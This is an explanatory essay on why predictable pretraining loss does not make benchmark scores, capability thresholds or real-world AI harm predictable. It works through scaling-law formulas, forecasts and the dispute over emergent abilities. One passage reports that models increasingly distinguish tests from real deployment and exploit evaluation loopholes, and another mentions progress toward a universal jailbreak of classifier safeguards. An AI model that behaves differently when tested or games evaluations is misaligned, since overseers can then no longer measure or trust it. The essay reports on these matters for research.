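# Why predictable training loss does not make AI risk predictable

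## What is being predicted: loss, scores, thresholds and harm

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by repeatedly guessing the next piece of text. Developers can forecast how good a model's guesses will be well before they pay to train it, but it is much harder to forecast whether the model will be dangerous. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that such models combine a predictable average error over a broad body of text with specific abilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict.

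A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and puts out, usually a word or a fragment of one. In training, the model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make it up) to reduce the error. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", which narrows down the next word a good deal. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training loss is the average of these errors. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth, so lower is better. Developers also measure loss on text they withheld from training, because a model can get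 a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, and Ganguli and colleagues describe the deviations from the fitted line as tiny. In their examples, individual abilities improved much less smoothly. No version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of three-digit additions right, but the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

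The two patterns are compatible because an average can be easier to predict than its parts. Loss averages over all the text a model is tested on, and three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of it. If sums made up one token in a million, a model could go from failing at them to doing them well, and the average would change by only a few millionths, too little to notice on the loss curve.

Researchers dispute how abrupt such jumps are. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount a reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the jumps disappeared when they scored the arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of all-or-nothing accuracy. This is a fair point about the metric, but someone who needs the right sum still needs the whole answer to be correct. Ganguli and colleagues estimated, only anecdotally, that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

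Surprises also come from abilities that nobody has thought to test. The Anthropic team gave models of up to 52 billion parameters short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for the risk-scoring software COMPAS. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones (for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92). The researchers think nobody should use a language model for this. They used the example to show that the ability and its bias grew with model size, and that nobody would have known without testing for them. In a separate test on models of the same family, the toxicity of the text rose steadily with model size, so a falling loss did not guarantee less toxic output.

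### Four steps from compute to harm

There are four steps between a training budget and someone being injured. The first is from compute to loss. A developer enters the planned compute, model size and amount of data into a scaling law (a formula fitted to earlier and usually smaller training runs) and gets an expected loss.

The next step is to get from loss to a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU or a collection of programming problems. The score depends on the loss, but also heavily on post-training and elicitation, which come after the model has been trained to predict the next token. Post-training is further training, chiefly by reinforcement learning (which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward), that shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, software and extra attempts to get the model's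 best performance in testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce for governments, that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, among which they count letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Larger initial training runs still help. A forecast of next-token loss contains no information about how much post-training a company will do, or how well.

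Scores matter for safety once they are compared with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. This third step usually combines several scores with a judgement about what they mean outside the test. The verdict may be that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that crossing cannot be ruled out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

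What the evaluators would like to know is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they had before. Measuring it takes experiments on people, which can last for months while new models keep arriving. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes to estimate uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, with a regression of the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \ldots + \beta_n BM_n$$

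Here $U$ is the uplift, each $BM$ is a score on a public benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. Researchers still have to estimate the coefficients from human studies of older models, and the estimates will be misleading if the relation between score and uplift changes in the next generation.

A model that has crossed a threshold, such as one that can write working attack code, is a hazard, meaning something able to cause harm. Harm is damage that has happened to people, property or institutions. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The last step, from hazard to harm, also depends on who can get access to the model, which safeguards are in place, what attackers want and how well defenders have prepared, none of which are properties of the model. This step can remain uncertain even when the earlier ones look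 settled. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, the 2026 safety report found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that there is still substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because there are practical barriers to making biological and chemical weapons.

### What makes a quantity predictable

A quantity is predictable, in a sense that a developer or an official could use, when a forecast of it meets four conditions. The forecast's target is defined clearly enough that two people who look at the outcome will agree on whether the forecast came true. Somebody makes the forecast in advance and states its error. That error stays small over some stretch of time or scale, called the horizon.

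*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts much the same idea into a formula, which defines the unpredictability $\mathbb{Q}$ of an outcome as

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\leq t}),\, v\big) \right]$$

The target $V_{t+h}$ is a measurable outcome, such as correctness or safety, at a horizon $h$ after the present time $t$. The history $H_{\leq t}$ covers both the users and the AI systems up to now. The forecasting method $\hat{p}$ comes from the family $\mathcal{F}_b$ of methods that can be run within a budget $b$. The scoring rule $S$ penalises the forecast for its distance from the actual outcome $v$. Unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any method in $\mathcal{F}_b$ can achieve.

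It follows that a quantity can become more predictable without changing, because somebody finds a better method, and that there can be a limit to how much forecasts improve. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who knows this exactly still gets an average penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened), and further study will not lower it.

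Training loss meets all four conditions well. The target is one number, the forecast precedes the training run, the size of past errors is on record, and the fitted line has held over several orders of magnitude. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the law falsifiable because it would be wrong if loss stopped falling as compute rose. They say the popular companion claim, that new abilities will emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, is not falsifiable because it specifies no particular ability or date.

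Benchmark scores are harder to predict than training loss but easier than harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts an exercise in which forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 67.5%. They missed by a large margin, about ten points, but their forecast could be checked because it specified a benchmark and a score. Harm is the hardest to predict, often because there is no defined quantity to forecast. Bengio and colleagues note that cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited, so a forecast of "AI fraud next year" could not be checked against an agreed count.

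### Before training, before release, after release

Forecasts also differ in the information available when they are made. Loss forecasts are made before training, from the planned compute, data and number of parameters. Forecasting harm from the same plan also requires guessing what post-training and safeguards the model will have and who the customers will be.

Once training is over, the developer can run the model and try to predict what it will do among its users, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that even then creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities. A forecast at this stage typically extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) does this for rare bad outcomes. One experiment used eleven openly available models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and 85,601 distinct user prompts labeled "toxic". The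 risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with a token from a blocklist. The researchers used a small sample to forecast the worst score in a much larger set of prompts, repeated this 200 times with fresh draws, and reported the error as a factor. A factor of 8 means that the actual worst case was eight times as probable as the forecast. Most safety claims lack a stated error like this, but the researchers caution that theirs holds for one score and one collection of prompts.

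This kind of sampling relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in later use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which has made reliable testing before release harder. CADE Project, summarising the same review in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, reports that such evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour.

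After release, developers and regulators can watch what happens. The Anthropic paper describes an early case, AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could steer the game to any topic, which gave them access to the whole model through the game. Observations like this improve the next forecast, but they come when people are already using the system.

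### Why precision at the first step does not carry through

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer knows the exact loss of its next model, but models with that loss can score anywhere from 40% to 80% on a test of hacking skill, depending on post-training and tools. If the threshold is 60%, the developer still can't tell whether the model will cross it. Even if the model does cross, its yearly probability of leading to a serious attack could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on access and defences. Neither range comes from uncertainty about the loss, so a better loss forecast would not narrow either one.

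A forecaster doesn't need to know the steps from loss to harm perfectly. If the plausible scores ran from 5% to 20%, a rough forecast would be enough to say that the model will stay below the 60% threshold. But the error at each step must be small compared with the distance to the threshold, and the cases people worry about are the ones near it.

Another approach is to measure directly how risk changes with scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) attempts this in preregistered studies, in which the researchers fix their methods before they see results. For each of several risks, the paper estimates an exponent, a number that describes how fast the risk grows with scale. It gives the estimates with intervals and says that they are not a forecast. It also warns that a low exponent on a few benchmarks "could breed complacency while unmeasured or undetected risks grow faster". This approach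 still relies on benchmarks, so somebody still has to establish how those benchmarks relate to harm.

### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as Claude Fable 5 to the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Because the underlying model is the same, there is only one training loss, and a forecaster working from the compute would have produced one figure for both. The company did this again in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes its description of them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards".

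Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers requests to Fable 5 that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that look like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own hacking evaluations, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers set to block, while Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The same training loss therefore goes with opposite scores on the same kind of test, even before considering attackers.

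It is not obvious which release carries more risk. Mythos 5 offers its hacking skill openly, but only to a few people Anthropic has vetted. Fable 5 has the same skill behind safeguards that anyone may try to get past, and the hacking evaluations did not include attempts to evade them. Outside testers in a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. Anthropic concedes that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

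## From compute to loss: what scaling laws predict and what they leave out

To derive a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to a model much bigger than any they have trained. Developers do this because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they can't find good settings for it by trial and error.

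### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. These two terms shrink slowly as $N$ and $D$ grow, because the exponents are small. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

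Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as compute grows, developers should raise $N$ and $D$ by the same factor. An influential earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had led developers to use most of their extra compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, it implied a model 5.5 times as big trained on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier study's learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each stage of training. The schedule was the same length for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it is.

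They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly as much compute as training Gopher, a model four times its size, and Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. Both studies had found smooth curves but gave different advice, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the advice drawn from it is right.

### A worked example

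Putting Chinchilla's own numbers into the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute and increases $N$ and $D$ by the same factor, $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two shrinking terms become 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss comes to about 1.86.

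Ten times the compute has therefore lowered the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%. Because loss is an average of logarithms, this means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

OpenAI's version numbers roughly indicate how much compute separates two models. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Kantrowitz that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was an order of magnitude, and *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker at an OpenAI talk who put a whole-number step at a hundredfold. In the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Real generations also differ in data and design, but models whose losses differ by around 0.1 can seem very different to users. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on the multiple-choice test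 MMLU.

### What the refits changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the formula. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They were suspicious of the original uncertainty ranges because ranges that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

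They found that the paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

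The table applies each set of constants to the worked example.

| Constants | Floor $E$ | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times the compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.921 | 1.854 | 0.067 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |

The fall is small in all three rows, but the loss levels differ. The refit gives the larger model the same loss that the unrounded original gives the smaller one. Reading losses off a chart adds an error of about 0.01, too little to explain the difference. Fitting a law to one's own runs is a better basis for a forecast than borrowing published constants.

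The predicted loss also depends on the shape of the curve. In nearly all the published laws surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.05 when the formula has no floor. Starting from a loss of 1.94, such a law predicts 1.73 after a tenfold increase in compute, which is below the refit's floor of 1.82. Newer formulas are more accurate than Hoffmann and colleagues' on some tests. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the older formula's error was about three times as large as the new one's on extrapolations to bigger models, though the two were nearly equal on the farthest extrapolation.

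### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

Fitting past training runs well is easier than predicting the loss of a new one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2020 and 2022 studies did not check their predicted losses on larger models.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is compute and $c$ is a floor on the loss, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it. The report describes the forecast as highly accurate, but shows this on a chart and does not give the error as a number.

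The same report includes a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval. The forecast was mostly accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", giving the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have predicted a poor result.

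In a more recent test that is easier to check, the Marin team, which builds models in the open, registered a loss forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series, a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the team's own description, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the result. The team had fitted its scaling law using 300 times less compute than the large run took. If the loss was near 2, the forecast was off by about 0.004, whereas ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 in the table.

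### What has to stay the same

For these forecasts to work, the large run must use the same mix of data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), architecture and training recipe as the small runs, and the developer must have enough text to train it.

Changing the data mix can change the loss without making the model any better. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.11 on a collection of mathematics questions, so the same model would have a lower average loss on a test set with more code. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on web text alone and on code alone. The best split of compute between model size and amount of training data barely changed, but predicting the level of the loss still requires runs on the right mix. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that average loss gives clean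 trends but obscures gaps between kinds of text.

The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token passage is 1,940, its loss per token is 1.94. A tokenizer that splits the same passage into 800 longer tokens would give 2.43 per token, even if the model assigns the passage the same probability.

Loss also depends on the training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did noticeably worse when the learning-rate schedule overshot the length of the run by more than 25%, and that AdamW, a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters, gave lower losses than the one Gopher's developers had used. A different architecture needs its own scaling law. Researchers who study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, called experts, have added the number of experts to the formula.

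If the developer in the worked example cannot get more than 1.4 trillion tokens and uses all of the tenfold increase in compute to train a bigger model, the formula gives a loss of 1.89 instead of 1.86. The shortage of text therefore removes more than a third of the gain. The formula does not cover training repeatedly on the same text, because it assumes a bigger model always has a lower loss. A real model that is far too big for its data starts to memorise it and gets worse on new text.

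How close developers are to this limit is disputed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world and puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion. Each tenfold increase in compute calls for 3.16 times as much text, so this 20-fold gap would leave room for two or three more such increases if all of the text were usable. Caputo also reports that companies already seemed to be running into trouble.

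### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The first few generations of GPT models got their abilities mostly from pretraining, the stage of training on next-token prediction that scaling laws describe. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results did not depend much on post-training, and that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions with and without it.

By 2025 this had changed. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* the company named two things it was scaling up, unsupervised learning (its term for training of the next-token kind) and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. GPT-4.5 was a bet on the first. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 did. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Continuing the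 old trend would have meant about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

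According to the Chinchilla formula, cutting pretraining compute tenfold at this scale raises the loss by about 0.07. So unless OpenAI compensated with better data or a better architecture, GPT-5 may well be worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting the next token. It was still better at coding and search. In early 2025, someone with a perfect forecast of both losses could have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be the better model for those tasks.

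### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues explain why the reinforcement learning stage is harder to forecast than pretraining. The text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. The score it learns from is also invented by a designer, so it may not rise smoothly.

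Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly on training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly changed notation is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of withheld problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share it solves at the start. $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and $k$ sets the curve's steepness. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The results followed it closely.

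This is real progress, but the forecast covered only a doubling, compared with a factor of 300 for Delphi and 10,000 for GPT-4. The ceiling also depends on the recipe. It rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. In pretraining, the floor is supposed to be a property of the text that no change of recipe can lower. In reinforcement learning, developers are looking for better recipes, and finding one can take them past the ceiling that an earlier forecast gave.

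Pretraining loss can still help predict performance after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on worked examples and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well. A smaller check with a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text showed the same pattern. In the chess experiments, the best amount of reinforcement learning grew with total compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, its best share of the compute rose from 5% to 32%.

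These results may not carry over to other tasks. Zheng and colleagues found scaling laws for two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, that held for up to 100 times the compute of the small runs, but only after they replaced the average game score with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. In Craftax, they also found a range where the best model size fell as compute rose. They conclude that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. This matters for safety because a model might learn a dangerous skill in an environment where nobody has tried to fit a scaling law.

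### Compute while answering, and tools

A developer can also improve results after training has finished and the loss is fixed. One way is to let the model work for longer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions a method that does this by adding the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning. Another way is to let the model try several times. If it solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed, though someone still has to pick out the right one.

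Scaling laws also leave out the effect of tools. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could not add three-digit numbers. A model that has learned to call a calculator can, though learning this hardly changes its loss on ordinary text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* described better pretraining as a foundation for agents that use tools. That seems right, but the Chinchilla formula has no term for what a developer builds on that foundation.

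### What developers publish

Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula, their constants, and the size and training data of their model. A year later, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders mostly rely on estimates for the leading commercial models, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Fuller disclosures come from open projects such as Marin, and occasionally from companies. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that the reinforcement learning run for its model R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

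A published compute figure depends on what it counts. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model used to write training text for it. The figure also depends on whether it includes experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. These choices also matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover.

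Delphi suggests that forecasts of pretraining loss are as good as they have ever been, but those forecasts now cover a smaller share of training compute. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much beyond a year and thought that pretraining might well grow again. Still, if a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, its accurate forecast covers only half of its training compute.

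## From loss to benchmark scores: why a smooth average hides single tasks

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss doesn't determine how a model will answer the few hundred or few thousand questions in a benchmark. Predicting benchmark scores from loss is hard even for a model that has had no post-training, so the later stages of development can't fully explain the difficulty.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears. They worked through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score on multiple-choice tests, which are about the simplest kind of benchmark.

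### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer as a continuation of the question. With the sign reversed, this is the loss on that one answer. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself, $p_{\text{vocab}}$. It is a share of everything the model could have written next, including text that is not among the listed options. The next stage divides it by the total probability of the listed options:

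$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p_{\text{vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p_{\text{vocab}}(\text{option}_i)}$$

The evaluator then takes the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. Accuracy on the question is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

The researchers ran this calculation on twelve established benchmarks and five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), none with more than 13 billion parameters. The developers had released several sizes, or snapshots saved during training, so the researchers could estimate the compute used to train each version. For each question, they measured the correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. A correlation near 1 means that models with more compute nearly always did better on that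 question.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the log-likelihood stage in every model family studied. Converting log-likelihoods back to probabilities did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Normalizing over the listed options left only about 40% of the questions above 0.75, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

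The division makes scores much harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 10%, but it gives one tempting wrong answer 12% and the others 1% each. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3, yet it now gets the question wrong. The probability of the right answer guarantees a correct choice by itself only when it is above one half.

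Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows, presumably because better models are better at recognising plausible answers, and test writers make their wrong options plausible. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because the errors don't cancel. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model may get the question wrong or nothing may change, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. The researchers think this might be possible, but they leave it to future work.

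Some of the trouble comes from how evaluators present the questions. Held and colleagues tested their own models on three formats of MMLU. When the models had to answer with a letter, the best score was 82.0%, but compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the test. When the evaluators scored the text of each answer as a plain continuation, compute explained 68% of the variation, but the best score dropped to 57.7%. With a hybrid that lists the lettered options and scores the full text of each, compute explained 61% and the best score was 81.3%. The hybrid let the team forecast MMLU accuracy in two stages, from compute to loss on the MMLU questions and from that loss to accuracy. The second stage also worked on other developers' models, which the team had left out of the fit.

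This is good evidence that MMLU is not inherently unpredictable. But it relies on the loss on MMLU's own questions, not the loss on general text that developers forecast before training. Someone also has to find a suitable format for each new test.

### Long tasks

A multiple-choice question takes one decision, but breaking into a computer network or running a laboratory procedure takes many. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model must get every step right, and it gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is

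$$P = p^n = e^{-n\ell}, \qquad \ell = -\ln p$$

where $\ell$ is the loss per step. The number of steps multiplies the loss inside the exponent, so a small change in $\ell$ can make a large difference to $P$.

| Success per step | Loss per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
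| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the 50-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% lowers the loss by 0.054 and adds about 7 points to the overall success rate. Raising it from 95% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.041 but adds 53 points.

The same arithmetic magnifies forecasting errors, and few forecasts of any ability are accurate to within one percentage point. If a forecaster expects a model to get 97% of steps right and it gets 98%, the forecast success rate on the 50-step task is 22% and the actual rate is 36%.

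The steps in real tasks are not independent, which can lower or raise the chance of success. A model that misreads its instructions at the start may fail every later step, while an agent that checks its work can recover from mistakes. If it catches and repairs half of them, a 95% success rate per step becomes 97.5%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 28%. A developer can add this kind of checking in the software around the model, without any new training.

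Low success rates are also easy to miss. If a model's true success rate is 0.5%, it will fail every problem on a 128-problem test more than half the time. An evaluator who sees no successes cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is a modest improvement away from having it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is a typical example.

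Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), mentioned earlier, replied that the jumps come from the choice of metric and that a finer measure improves smoothly. The table above shows how both sides can be right about the same models. Grading single steps gives success rates of 90%, 95% and 99%, but grading the whole 50-step task shows two models that usually fail and a third that usually succeeds.

The reply does not establish the point that matters for risk, that the smooth measurement would have let someone forecast the jump. A smooth curve drawn after the large model exists shows that the improvement was gradual, but not that results from the small models were enough to predict when the whole task would start to work. To make that forecast, someone has to convert the smooth measure back into success on the whole task, and the conversion magnifies errors in the way just described.

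Smooth metrics can also be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 tests included the Brier score, which here covers the probabilities of all the options and doesn't jump when one option overtakes another. It tracked compute about as badly as the correct answer's probability among the listed options did, since it also depends on the wrong answers. Later work surveyed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it.

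Wei and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than it can sound. If smaller models all score zero on a task, extrapolating from those scores predicts zero for larger models too, but other measurements of the same smaller models might still help predict how larger ones will do.

### How often loss predicts a task

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related task scores to loss. They counted a task as predictable if some simple transformation made its score a straight-line function of the loss:

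$$f(y) = a\,g(x) + b$$

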